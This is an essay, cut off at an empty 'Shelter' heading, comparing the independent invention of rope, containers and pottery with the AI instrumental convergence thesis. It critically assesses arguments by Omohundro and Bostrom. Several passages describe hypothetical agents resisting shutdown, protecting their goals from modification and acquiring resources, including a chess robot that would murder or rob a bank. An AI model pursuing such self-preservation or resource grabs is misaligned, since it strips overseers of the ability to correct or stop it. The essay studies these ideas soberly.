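# Independent invention as a model for convergent instrumental goals in AI agents

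## Cultural universals, instrumental goals and the comparison between them

Independent invention happens when separate groups develop the same practice without learning it from each other or inheriting it from common ancestors. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that AI agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. The anthropological idea and the AI thesis rest on similar reasoning. People who want to carry water have few options other than a vessel. If that explains why people everywhere have containers, we need not assume an inborn urge to make them. Machines with quite different goals might act alike for a similar reason. Whether they would depends on how good the explanation is for humans and how much of it applies to machines.

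### Cultural universals and their causes

A cultural universal is a practice, tool or institution that occurs in all known human societies. The anthropologist Donald Brown gathered hundreds of candidates in a 1991 book, under the broader term "human universal", which also covers features of behaviour and mind. The list reached a much larger public when the psychologist Steven Pinker printed it in *The Blank Slate*. That version (Brown, 2002, *Human Universals*) includes containers, shelter, spears, levers, tools for cutting and pounding, and "tying material (i.e., something like string)". The entries are arranged alphabetically rather than by cause, so a reader could easily suppose that a tool such as string is universal for the same reason as an emotion such as sexual jealousy.

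Nativism is the view that a universal trait comes from an inborn feature of the human mind. It is an attractive explanation for thumb sucking or wariness around snakes, but a much less obvious one for string. One can accept nativism for some universals and not others. Looking back on the book in *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown (2017) called many of the listed universals strictly cultural, such as cooking on fire, but held that many others pointed to a rich human nature.

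*Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) traces most if not all universals to three causes. One is the diffusion of ancient and generally very useful traits, such as tool making, the use of fire and cooking. These seem to have existed in the earliest human populations, and people took them along wherever they settled. Brown's use of "diffusion" covers two different histories. In the narrower sense, diffusion is the spread of a practice by contact and copying. When several groups have a practice because their shared ancestors already had it, the better term is common descent, which appears to fit all three of Brown's examples.

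Some universals also arise because cultures reflect the same physical facts. Most people in every society are right-handed, and cultures that prefer one hand for greetings and oaths prefer the right. Kinship terms everywhere correspond more or less closely to the relationships that sexual reproduction creates. In a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye also means a little person, apparently because people see a small reflection of themselves when they look into someone else's eye.

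The remaining cause is the operation, structure and evolution of the human mind. Brown attributes emotions, classification, in-group bias and reciprocity to it, and argues that whatever is constant through all societies must be due to something that goes with people wherever they go. Human nature does go with people everywhere, but people also meet gravity and weather everywhere, so constancy alone is not enough to distinguish an inborn feature of the mind from a fixed feature of the world.

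Independent invention combines two of Brown's three causes, the reflection of physical facts and the workings of the human mind. The first comes closest to it. Speakers of unrelated languages, for example, made the same observation about the pupil and named it with the same metaphor, which can be explained without an instinct for naming pupils. But a word only records a fact, whereas people make a pot to deal with one. They must want water in a place where there is none and see what would get it there, and both the want and the reasoning belong to the human mind. Independent invention therefore relies on a good deal of human nature, but not on an inborn feature dedicated to pots.

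Brown says that inborn motives direct people towards a few goals, such as food and mates, which they can reach by a potentially infinite variety of means. This seems hard to reconcile with so many peoples having settled on vessels and string. The convergence is less surprising if the means are described in general terms, because there are endless ways to design a container but few things that can replace one.

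It is hard to tell the possible histories apart. Brown concedes that the sampling behind claims of universality has mostly not been rigorous, but thinks that even two societies can be informative if they differ enough. His example is *First Contact*, a documentary with footage that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s, when they became the first outsiders to enter a high valley in New Guinea. The prospectors and the valley's people had much in common that would be hard to explain by borrowing. This is evidence against recent diffusion but not against common descent, because both groups had the same distant ancestors.

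### Instrumental goals in AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes the actions most likely to bring about some goal. This definition follows *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. To Omohundro, it doesn't matter whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else it wants. "Wants" here means the outcomes that the system's choices favour, and doesn't imply feelings.

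*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) presents an early version of the convergence thesis. Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems will tend to model and improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

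The standard illustration is a chess robot from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's utility function (a rule that assigns a score to each outcome) rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so the plan with the highest expected score includes preventing anyone from unplugging it. The robot's algorithms need computing power, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the best plan also includes acquiring both. The robot would even resist a proposal to have it play checkers on the side, since that would mean less chess. It pursues survival and money although neither is in its utility function. Omohundro extends the example to murder and bank robbery, reasoning that the function penalizes neither.

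The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, would be more likely to succeed if they attained any of several instrumental values. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. His formulation avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people in present-day societies have no drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for them because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things they care about.

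Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. Self-preservation is useful because an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals, since an agent whose final goals change will stop working toward its present ones. Cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and better information, tends to improve decisions on any subject. Technological perfection is the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into valued outputs, and resource acquisition supplies more inputs.

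Bostrom attaches exceptions to nearly all of these goals. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might alter its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself, and Bostrom cites the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that starts late may find that rivals already hold everything within reach. Because they depend on so many conditions, the convergent goals resemble what Brown calls a conditional universal, a trait that appears whenever a certain condition holds. Calluses are a biological analogy, since many hands have none but the rule that sustained friction produces them is universal.

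For two agents with unrelated goals, take one that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds, as in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on an online reference site. The products need not share a single element. Yet both agents have to move energy from where it is to where they work, and the best way of doing so probably varies little with the product. The article also gives a semi-formal definition. Let U be an agent's utility function, and let π range over the plans open to it. An ideally effective agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

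π* = argmax over π of E[U | π]

A class of plans is convergent if it contains the optimal plan for most goals that can be specified compactly; Arbital sets the threshold at an admittedly arbitrary 90 per cent. An agent's utility function need not include a term for such plans. Similarly, everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a separate drive to buy tickets.

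### The comparison as an argument

A hasty nativist makes the same mistake about pots as the one about the passengers. The comparison with anthropology nonetheless seems to have no literature of its own, which is a little surprising. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves that in certain formal environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. It lists earlier studies of convergence in economics (turnpike theory, which concerns paths of accumulation that tend to be optimal), biology (convergent evolution) and computer vision (the edge detectors that networks reliably learn), but it doesn't mention cultures. Arbital comes nearer to the comparison with a thought experiment in which explorers find metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can tell that somebody built the structure before they know what it is for, because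 so many purposes would call for moving materials and energy. An archaeologist might reason the same way about an unfamiliar tool. But the story has only one set of builders, so it gives no evidence about whether several would have invented the same thing separately.

The comparison is therefore an argument to assess, with no established theory behind it. It has six premises:

1. A common practical problem with few solutions can explain a universal practice, without an instinct for that practice.
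2. Some cultural universals really did arise in that way.
3. AI agents with different final goals face common practical problems.
4. Those problems have few good solutions.
5. Capable agents find these solutions and pursue them.
6. They do so independently of one another.

So AI agents with different final goals will converge on similar means, and the convergence needs no shared objective.

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

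| Human societies | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Culture | Agent |
| Tool or practice, such as a pot or a rope | Strategy, such as avoiding shutdown |
| Instinct for making the tool | Built-in disposition towards the strategy |
| Contact, or shared ancestors | Copying, or a shared source |

The comparison is weakest in the top row. A culture consists of many people over many generations, and only one of them has to invent the pot before the rest can copy it. A single agent must find the strategy by itself or have it from the start.

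Premises 3 to 5 would be enough, if true, to predict that agents will behave alike. The human cases add an example of the same kind of explanation at work on real agents. This helps answer a view that Turner and colleagues report, citing Pinker among others, that worries about power-seeking machines come from crediting AI with human instincts. If even humans make containers without a container instinct, then an AI agent's lack of human instincts doesn't prove that it will not resist shutdown. But this reply has force only if some universals actually arose by separate invention. If every universal had spread from a single origin, with all rope descended from one ancient rope, the first premise could still be true, but there would be no cases of it.

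The human cases give less support to the claim that different final goals lead to common problems. Peoples who make pots belong to the same species and share most of their needs, including the need for water, whereas the paperclip maker and the diamond maker share no final goal. For agents like these, the support has to come from arguments such as Omohundro's and Bostrom's.

The premise that good solutions are few underlies the anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser's principle of limited possibilities and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "forced move". The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) restates convergence in terms that show how much this premise can vary in strength, since an intermediate goal may be a necessary precondition of the final one or merely a "good trick". Remaining switched on is close to a precondition for a chess robot, and hiring a tutor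 is a trick. Usefulness alone does not make a goal convergent, because a better option may exist. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco when a $400 ticket would also get the traveller there. People who accept that good solutions are few can also disagree about which they are. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) discusses Mark Waser's objection that cooperation and trade are convergent too, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. The paper's model predicts trade only for as long as it gains the agent more than taking the resources by force or other means.

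Bostrom's formulation uses the word "implying" to move from the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness, other people and the rule of law also matter. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) leaves the same gap when it concludes that a chess player "should" try not to be turned off. This is a claim about what a player with one goal should do, not a prediction of what a system with several goals will do. Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue such things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and argues that the leading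 defences of convergence do not establish it. The six premises do not establish it either, and the independent invention of pots and rope is not enough evidence for it.

Unlike the other conditions, independence is needed to explain why agents act alike. If agents had copied a strategy from one another or taken it from a shared source, it would still be correct to predict that they would act alike, but their common problem would no longer explain the similarity. Likewise, if two neighbouring villages make the same pot because one learned it from the other, the problem they share doesn't explain why their pots are alike.

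## Explaining a universal practice without an instinct

The premise that a common practical problem can explain a universal practice contains two claims. The first is that a practice can exist in every society without being innate, and one credible alternative to an instinct is enough to establish this. The second is that the problem actually produced the practice in the societies that have it. This is harder to establish, because the common problem has to explain the practice better than every alternative does, including copying.

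### Universality as evidence of an instinct

Dennett (1995) argues in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that the presence of a behaviour in widely separated cultures "goes no way at all towards showing" a genetic predisposition for it. As far as he knows, hunters in every culture throw their spears pointed end first, but this obviously doesn't mean that people have a gene for doing so. Most hunters can work out for themselves which end should go first, and the rest will copy them or be told.

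Universality is poor evidence of an instinct when a practice is so useful that people would probably adopt it without one. But if people everywhere tied their string with the same useless extra loop, an inborn habit would be worth considering, along with a common origin.

One of Dennett's main targets is the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1978 that genetic explanations should concentrate on the least rational human behaviours, since culture is least likely to mimic those. Yet Wilson also took the fact that all human cultures are territorial as clear proof that people are born predisposed to defend territory. Dennett would not be surprised if they were, since many other species are. But he objects that people have good reasons to keep some space for themselves in so many situations that they might well do so without an inborn predisposition. Wilson also thought that the early civilizations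 of Egypt, China, Mexico and other places were too similar for chance or cultural contact to explain. Dennett replies that people may have reinvented the same things, and that each similarity needs to be examined separately.

This reverses a familiar inference in biology. The usefulness of an obviously useful feature of an animal's body is a reason to think that natural selection produced it, but people may simply have thought of an obviously useful behaviour. Dennett once played Maze War, an early computer game in which players hunted each other through corridors. After several opponents had shot him from behind, he backed into a dead end and waited with his finger on the trigger, then realized that he was behaving like a moray eel in its hole. Humans and moray eels are distantly related, but the layout of the maze and his wish not to be shot are enough to explain the resemblance. Dennett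 thinks that biologists could mistake a shared trick for an instinct in octopuses, which show no sign of learning from one another but are clever enough to discover the same trick individually.

He suggests testing such cases by imagining a roomful of roughly rational robots with no genetic ancestry and asking whether they would soon settle into the behaviour. If they would, it isn't surprising that humans do it everywhere, and the behaviour probably has nothing to do with our primate heritage. The test is good for showing that a universal practice need not come from an instinct. It is less useful for showing that people reached the practice by reasoning, because it shows only that they could have, and they may have copied it instead. The robots must also have some goals to begin with. Rational robots that didn't mind getting wet might never build a roof, so the test can rule out an instinct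 for building but not an inborn dislike of cold and rain.

### Forced moves and limited possibilities

Dennett takes the term "forced move" from chess, where it means the only move that will stave off disaster. The move is necessary only for someone who wants a certain result in certain circumstances. Neither the rules nor the laws of physics compel the player to make it, since the player can always choose to lose or kick over the table. Dennett adds that the more widespread the circumstances, the more widespread the necessity. All living things, for instance, have to take in materials and energy because complex structures break down without them. He uses "Good Trick" for a move that is excellent but may have alternatives. He writes that his retreat in Maze War felt like a forced move but was at least a Good Trick.

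The number of alternatives also affects what we can infer from a similarity. Dennett imagines that we contact intelligent beings on another planet. It wouldn't be surprising if they used our arithmetic, because arithmetic is correct and variations on it are not. But if they wrote their numbers with our digits, we would be sure of some historical connection, since countless other shapes would work equally well. Counting in tens falls between these cases, because it is fairly obvious for creatures with ten fingers, but the Maya counted in twenties. Reinvention is therefore most plausible where there are good reasons to choose one solution over the others, and shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying.

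Goldenweiser's principle of limited possibilities, from a 1913 essay, is less closely tied to practical problems than its name might suggest. The encyclopedia article *Goldenweiser, Alexander* summarizes the essay as an argument, against the diffusionists, that limited possibilities make cultural similarities inevitable. Diffusionists explained such similarities by contact and migration. Goldenweiser accepted that practices spread this way but denied that it could explain all the similarities.

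Goldenweiser argues that cultures have fairly few types of custom, which recur, whereas a custom can have a great many possible origins. One of his examples is the rule against killing or eating a certain animal. The animal may itself be sacred, like the snake in India, or it may be an incarnation of an ancestor or the totem of a clan. People may also associate it with evil spirits, consider it unclean or keep it as a pet. Among the Inuit, the rule protects caribou during the season for hunting sea animals, and sea animals during the season for hunting caribou. All these histories lead to much the same prohibition. If there are many possible origins and few possible customs, some of the origins must lead to the same custom. Goldenweiser calls this convergence, and he thinks the case for it gets stronger as the possible sources become more numerous and the possible results fewer.

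Goldenweiser's example shows that practices can become alike even when people adopt them for unrelated reasons, such as reverence for snakes and fondness for dogs. In that respect, it is closer to the case of AI agents with different final goals than to that of thirsty people who all need something to hold water. It doesn't support the causal claim, though, because the people in it aren't trying to solve the same problem.

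Goldenweiser's essay discusses examples similar to pots and rope only in a footnote. The anthropologist Robert Lowie had listed cases in which logic or physics restricts the options. For example, there are a limited number of ways to fasten a skin to a drum, because the skin must stay stretched over an opening and most ways of attaching it won't do that. Goldenweiser treats these cases as special instances of his own principle.

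He calls his remarks "strictly theoretical" and says he won't present any historically verifiable cases. He reasons that most of the origins he describes must have occurred somewhere, but admits that a plausible origin doesn't establish what happened in a particular case. His reasoning makes similarity without a dedicated instinct quite likely, which is enough for the negative claim, but it leaves open whether any given practice arose from a common problem.

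The anthropologist Franz Boas, with whom Goldenweiser had discussed the principle, stated the practical version more directly. In a 1920 paper reprinted in *Race, Language and Culture* (Boas, 1940), he wrote that similar customs can arise where a problem "may be solved by a limited number of methods only". His example is marriage, which can unite one man with one woman, one man with several women, one woman with several men, or several men with several women. All four forms exist, so we shouldn't be surprised that peoples in different parts of the world adopted the same one independently.

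Boas takes it for granted that marriage is universal. The short list of possible forms explains only why the same forms recur, not why people everywhere marry or why some forms are much rarer than others. Boas attributes the rarity of group marriage and of marriages between one woman and several men to economic conditions and to the sexual instinct of the higher animals. His explanation therefore relies partly on an instinct, although not one for a particular form of marriage.

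A simple calculation shows the difference between a practice that recurs and one that is universal. Suppose that n peoples each choose one of k equally good solutions, without influencing each other. The probability that they all choose the same one is:

P = k × (1/k)ⁿ = k¹⁻ⁿ

If two peoples choose independently between two equally good solutions, the probability that they choose the same one is one half. For ten peoples, it is 1 in 512. When there are a few equally good solutions, many peoples will therefore share a solution by coincidence, but hardly ever will all of them. A single solution can become universal through independent choices only if it is clearly better than the alternatives, which is what Dennett means by a forced move. If no solution is clearly better, the practice can be universal only if the word for it covers several solutions, as "marriage" covers all four of Boas's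 forms.

### The same practice from different causes

In an 1896 paper, Boas had already attacked the assumption that the same custom always has the same cause. Many anthropologists of the time relied on this assumption. When they found similar customs among distant peoples, they concluded that the human mind obeyed the same laws everywhere, and some went on to construct a single history of development for all humanity.

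Boas offers masks as a counterexample. Some people wear a mask so that the spirit of a disease won't recognize them. Others wear one to frighten away hostile spirits by impersonating a spirit, to commemorate a dead person, or to act out a myth. Clans can also form in opposite ways. Among the Navaho, according to one researcher whom Boas cites, independent groups joined together, while on the North Pacific coast larger groups split up. Some geometric designs began as pictures of real things and were simplified over time, others came from symbols or craft techniques, and some were geometric from the start. Boas therefore insists that researchers establish the causes of a custom before comparing its occurrences. He adds that the simpler a custom is, the more likely it is to have arisen from different sources in different places.

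Boas's objection is a serious difficulty for the causal claim, because pots and string are very simple. One group might have made its first containers to carry water, another to store seeds and a third to keep embers alight. None of them would have needed an instinct for making containers, but they wouldn't have had exactly the same problem either. The objection doesn't weaken the negative claim and, if anything, supports it, since every additional route to a practice is another way people could have reached it without an instinct. Goldenweiser later used the same kind of observation as his main argument for convergence.

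Copying is a rival explanation that also requires no instinct. Smith, Malinowski and colleagues (1927) argued about it in *Culture*, using the example of a wooden match. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith, who believed that civilization had spread from Egypt, imagined a European traveller finding a match in a place no European had visited before. Any sensible person, he argued, would conclude that it came, directly or indirectly, from people who had learned of the original invention. Smith points out that a match seems obvious now, but people had been making fire for countless centuries before anyone thought of it. His warning also applies to forced moves, because we can easily overestimate how obvious a solution was when we already know it.

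The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski replied that different people repeatedly make the same modern invention, and cited the disputes over who invented calculus, the steam engine and the telephone. He had also seen Melanesians use matches that they got from traders and couldn't make themselves. When matches ran short during the war, they went back to making fire by friction. This is a good answer to Smith's example of the match, because matches had never become part of their culture. The disputes over inventions are weaker evidence, since the rivals often belonged to the same scientific world and had read many of the same books. Goldenweiser used the term "dependent convergence" for similarities that develop from different sources under a common cultural influence.

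Lowie's *Culture & Ethnology* (1917) describes a case whose history is known. Europeans learned to make paper from the Arabs, who had a paper factory in Baghdad by 795 and had themselves learned the technique from the Chinese. Nobody has an instinct for making paper, and people who write share the problem of finding a cheap material to write on. But Europeans had paper because someone showed them how to make it, and their need for it explains at most why they bothered to learn.

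People may not learn a practice even when they share the problem it solves and live near others who could teach them. The Hopi villages of Arizona stood on three mesas no more than eight miles apart. Lowie reports that people on the eastern mesa made pottery, while those on the central mesa used pots constantly but did not know how to make them. They got their pots from others. If every community needed pots, then, all of them might come to use pots while only some made them.

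### The case of language

The linguist Daniel Everett applies the idea of a common problem to language. *Language: The Cultural Tool* (2012) argues that language is a tool people invented because they needed to communicate, and that its universality doesn't require an inborn grammar. As with the spears, the negative part of the argument is stronger. If every society needs to share information and plan together, the presence of language in every society doesn't by itself prove that grammar is innate.

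Some reviewers of the book replied that this argument doesn't rule out a biological readiness for language, and they seem to be right. Chimpanzees also live in groups and deal with rivals, food and danger, but they haven't invented a language, so shared problems can't explain why only humans have one. Shared problems could still help explain why human languages have certain features in common, provided that humans already have the memory, vocal control and interest in other minds that language requires.

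In *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009), Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argue that strict universals are much rarer in language than linguists had supposed. They describe the patterns that do recur as engineering solutions that satisfy several constraints at once, including cultural history and the limits of human cognition. On this view, the human mind helps determine which solutions work. A sentence has to be short enough for a speaker to plan and a listener to remember, so speakers with a different kind of mind might well have settled on different grammars.

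### Why a solver needs an evolved mind

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides give evolution a larger role in explaining why people behave alike across cultures. As Dennett presents their view, the mind is like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that natural selection shaped to deal with recurring problems such as threats, contagion and social exchange.

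Cosmides and Tooby drew part of their evidence from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. In most experiments, fewer than half of the students choose correctly. The puzzle becomes much easier, though its logic is the same, when the cards stand for customers in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the task is to catch underage drinkers. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that people do well on versions they can treat as catching someone who breaks a social contract.

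This is much better evidence of an evolved mechanism than universality alone. An agent that reasoned purely by logic would find the two versions equally easy, so people's uneven performance has to be explained by how their minds work. Dennett thinks highly of the research and says the hypothesis had so far stood up well to attempts to refute it. But he complains that researchers in this field often forget the duller explanation that people in different places found the same forced move independently. Even if the mind is a set of special-purpose tools, people can use those tools to reinvent a practice that others have already found. A nativist still has to show that a particular practice is not a sensible response to fairly recent conditions.

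That demand is fair, but it also applies to the other side. Someone who attributes a practice to rediscovery has to show that people did rediscover it. Otherwise, the dispute establishes only that both explanations are possible.

The two explanations are also less opposed than they look, because someone still has to find a forced move. Dennett says that anyone "with an ounce of wit" can see such a move, which leaves the source of that wit to be explained. A chess player must know the rules, want to win and notice the threat. Someone who makes string must realize that twisted fibres are stronger than loose ones and have hands that can twist them. As with pots, none of this requires an inborn desire for the product.

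How much each factor explains depends on the comparison. Human hands and minds mostly explain why humans make string and horses don't. But the same hands and minds could make an equally intricate, useless object, so the reason humans make string and don't all make such an object must be that people often need to tie things. Lowie makes a similar point about the account of imagination in psychology textbooks, comparing it to answering a question about a man's character by saying he is a vertebrate. The account fits the invention of paper, but it fits the steam engine and the sewing machine just as well.

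An evolved ability can also be fairly general. The anthropologist Donald Symons had argued that there can be no general problem solver because there is no such thing as a general problem. Dennett answers that there is no such thing as a general wound either, yet the body has a way of healing wounds of almost any shape. He thinks it is an empirical question how general human reasoning is. He expects it to consist of many specialized mechanisms that people combine so flexibly that, for many purposes, we can treat the result as all-purpose good sense.

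A move is therefore forced only for solvers with certain abilities and knowledge. Tying a knot is an obvious way to join two cords for someone with fingers and some idea of what a knot does. A solver that lacks either may never tie a knot, even with the same cords and the same need to join them.

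## Were rope, containers and shelter invented independently?

If a hundred societies make rope, people may have invented rope a hundred times or only once. Counting the societies doesn't tell us which.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a table of marriage and kinship customs among some 350 peoples to a meeting in London. He argued that certain customs occurred together too often for chance to explain. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of these peoples were separate cases, since some might have got their customs from a common source. Cases that share a source are not independent evidence, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

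Shared ancestry can make agreement much weaker evidence of a forced move. In the earlier example, ten peoples chose separately between two equally good solutions, and the chance that they would all agree was 1 in 512. If they descend from only two older groups and have kept whatever their ancestors chose, there were only two separate choices, and the chance of agreement rises to one half.

Dates can help rule out common descent. If a practice first appeared long after two populations separated, neither can have inherited it from their shared ancestors. A date before the separation is less decisive, since people can lose a practice and invent it again.

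Geography is more useful for detecting diffusion. If every society in an unbroken chain of neighbours has a practice, they are unlikely to have each invented it. A wide gap with no trace of the practice is a reason to suspect separate origins, but nobody can say exactly how wide the gap has to be.

Researchers can also build family trees of techniques, as they have for some weaving traditions, by comparing the details that different groups share, especially arbitrary ones. Or they can run experiments that test Dennett's question about his imaginary robots on people who have never seen a technique.

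### Rope and knots

The oldest known piece of cord is about six millimetres long. It was stuck to the underside of a stone flake at Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in southern France, in a layer between 41,000 and 52,000 years old. *Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications* (Hardy, Moncel and colleagues, 2020) identifies the material as inner bark, probably from a conifer. Someone had twisted three bundles of fibre in one direction, then twisted them together in the other, which keeps a cord from unravelling.

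The archaeologist Marie Soressi told Scientific American that she was "not 100 percent convinced" that the find was string, though she considered it by far the best evidence that the Neanderthals at the site made any. *Unveiling bast fiber production in Upper Paleolithic North China* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as the earliest direct evidence of cordage.

The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours more than half a million years ago. If both populations inherited cord from their shared ancestors, cord must be at least ten times as old as this fragment. The fragment is also compatible with the two populations having invented cord separately, or with one having learned it from the other, since they met and interbred at roughly the time it was made.

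Fibres rot, so the oldest find gives only a minimum age for string. *The Ties That Bind* (Kaaronen, Henrich and colleagues, 2025) cites strung beads and ornaments from 120,000 to 160,000 years ago. It also cites wear on shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which suggests that people were tying knots there more than 70,000 years ago. Most of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from a dispersal some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, so these ancestors may well have taken string with them. The beads don't prove it, because sinew or a strip of leather would also have held them, as Hardy and colleagues note of other early beads.

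Signs of rope making then appear in places thousands of kilometres apart. In *Rope making in the Aurignacian of Central Europe*, Conard and Rots (2024) used experiments to show how people could have made rope with a perforated ivory baton, more than 35,000 years old, from a German cave. *The invisible plant technology of Prehistoric Southeast Asia* presents indirect evidence of basket and rope making in the Philippines between 39,000 and 33,000 years ago. In northern China, Liu and colleagues found microscopic traces of hemp and flax on stone tools from 28,000 to 18,000 years ago. We would expect this pattern whether people carried the technique around the world or several groups invented it independently.

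Knots contain more detail than a scrap of cord. Kaaronen and colleagues carried out the first systematic global comparison of them, using 338 knots from 86 societies or archaeological traditions over 12,000 years. Descriptions of living peoples supplied 244 of the knots, and archaeological finds supplied the other 94. The researchers included only knots they had a picture of, because many ethnographers had confused one knot with another.

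Two drawings of the same knot can look quite different, so the team translated each knot into numbers. The method is to follow the string from one end and number each crossing on first reaching it. A second pass along the string records the crossings in order, with a minus sign wherever the string goes underneath. For an overhand knot, the simplest of all knots, this gives:

−1 2 −3 1 −2 3

Every crossing appears twice, once from above and once from below. The code changes if one starts at the other end or views the knot from behind, so the researchers generated all the versions. They then divided the codes into overlapping pairs, such as "−1 2" and "2 −3", and counted how often each pair occurred. If a and b are the lists of counts for two knots, the distance between the knots is:

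d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 0 for identical knots and 1 for knots with no pairs in common.

Kaaronen and colleagues found 33 knots that recur across cultures. The most widespread is the sheet bend, which joins two cords and is common in fishing nets. It appears in 29 cultures, the overhand knot in 24, the reef knot in 23 and the cow hitch, which fastens a cord around an object, in 20. If neighbours had copied most of these knots from each other, identical knots should tend to come from societies that are close together. But pairs of identical knots came from societies about as far apart as other pairs did. This is good evidence against recent diffusion as the general explanation. They acknowledge that the common knots could either be easy to invent or have been inherited from the very distant past.

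The overhand knot could easily have been invented many times, since tying it only requires passing a string through its own loop. Independent invention is a harder explanation for the sheet bend, which is more complicated than the reef knot and yet more widespread. The sheet bend is especially common among Austronesian peoples, whose languages and many customs share an origin, and Kaaronen and colleagues think that social learning spread the knot across that region. Galton's problem therefore applies here too, because the 29 cultures are not 29 independent cases.

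Other knots have a more limited range. In the sample, a bowline variant called the Boas bowline occurs only in the Arctic, from north-eastern Siberia to Greenland, which suggests a shared tradition. The study's tree diagram can't by itself show whether knots share an origin, because it groups them by similarity rather than descent.

People who try to tie a reef knot often tie the granny knot by mistake, which is less secure. The granny knot appears in only 8 cultures, compared with 23 for the reef knot, even though experiments suggest that it comes more naturally. If people everywhere had worked out their knots with little help, we might expect to find the granny knot more often. Among the Navajo, it was the "knot of the dead", and people avoided it except when preparing a body for burial. Societies apparently keep the knots that hold and discard those that slip. This could have happened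 separately in many traditions or in a few that later spread, but either way the reef knot is probably not something that each person finds obvious.

String figures such as cat's cradle solve no practical problem, so it is hard to see why unrelated peoples would need the same elaborate design. *A global cross-cultural analysis of string figures* (Kaaronen et al., 2024) compared 826 figures from 92 societies and found 83 recurring designs, some of them distributed worldwide. The paper raises the possibility of shared ancient origins. If the designs do have a common origin, string must be at least as old as they are.

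The evidence weakly favours common descent for rope. Beads suggest that people had string before the main dispersal from Africa, and groups that already had it would have had no reason to reinvent it. Kaaronen and colleagues also assume that people mostly learn knots from others, because trial and error is slow and a bad knot can be fatal. No find yet shows that a population without rope invented it.

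### Containers and pottery

Carrying devices such as bags, baskets and slings occur in all known societies, including those that live by hunting, fishing and gathering. They may be very old, and some researchers have suggested that the first was a baby sling, which would have become useful once our ancestors walked upright and had less hair for an infant to hold. A sling would have been useful three million years ago, but that doesn't show that anyone had made one by then.

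The oldest signs of containers date from about 100,000 years ago, when people in South Africa and the Near East seem to have kept ochre, a mineral pigment, in seashells. This shows that they knew what a container was for, but not that they could make one. Containers made of wood and stalagmite appear about 50,000 years ago, and baskets and nets about 30,000 years ago. Bags of skin or bark would usually have rotted, so these dates, like those for rope, are minimum ages.

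Even when a container is available, using it isn't obvious to everyone. Psychologists in Australia asked 106 children aged three to seven to carry as many toys as they could to another room in one trip. The experimenter pointed out a basket among the toys but didn't suggest a use for it. Only 24 per cent of the three-year-olds used the basket, compared with 79 per cent of the seven-year-olds. The older children may have reasoned better, but they had also had more years to watch adults carry things in containers.

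The evidence doesn't show whether containers in general come from common descent or independent invention. Common descent is perhaps more likely, since people moving into new territory would have had good reason to bring their bags.

Pottery is a much better test because it is more recent and fired clay survives. The oldest known pots, from Xianrendong Cave in southern China, are about 20,000 years old. Pottery appeared more than 11,000 years ago in West Africa, at Ounjougou in Mali, and more than 7,000 years ago in the Brazilian Amazon. The populations of these regions had separated before the oldest known pots were made, so it is very unlikely that they inherited pottery from a common ancestral population.

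It is also hard to explain all three by diffusion. The pots in Mali are older than those of the Near East, which lies on the land route from China. People had lived in South America for thousands of years before pottery appeared there, and their ancestors don't seem to have brought it from Asia.

In the 1960s, the archaeologists Betty Meggers, Clifford Evans and Emilio Estrada nevertheless argued that Japanese fishermen had drifted across the Pacific and introduced pottery to Ecuador. They relied on similarities in decoration between early pots from the two places. This was a reasonable kind of evidence to look for, since decoration is more arbitrary than the shape of a bowl. But archaeologists later found older pottery elsewhere in South America, so contact with Japan was no longer needed to explain the continent's first pottery.

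Pottery was probably invented independently at least three times, in East Asia, Africa and South America. But we can't count every region with early pots as a separate origin. Pottery reached Alaska less than 3,000 years ago, for example, and it resembles Siberian pottery closely enough that diffusion is the usual explanation.

### Shelter

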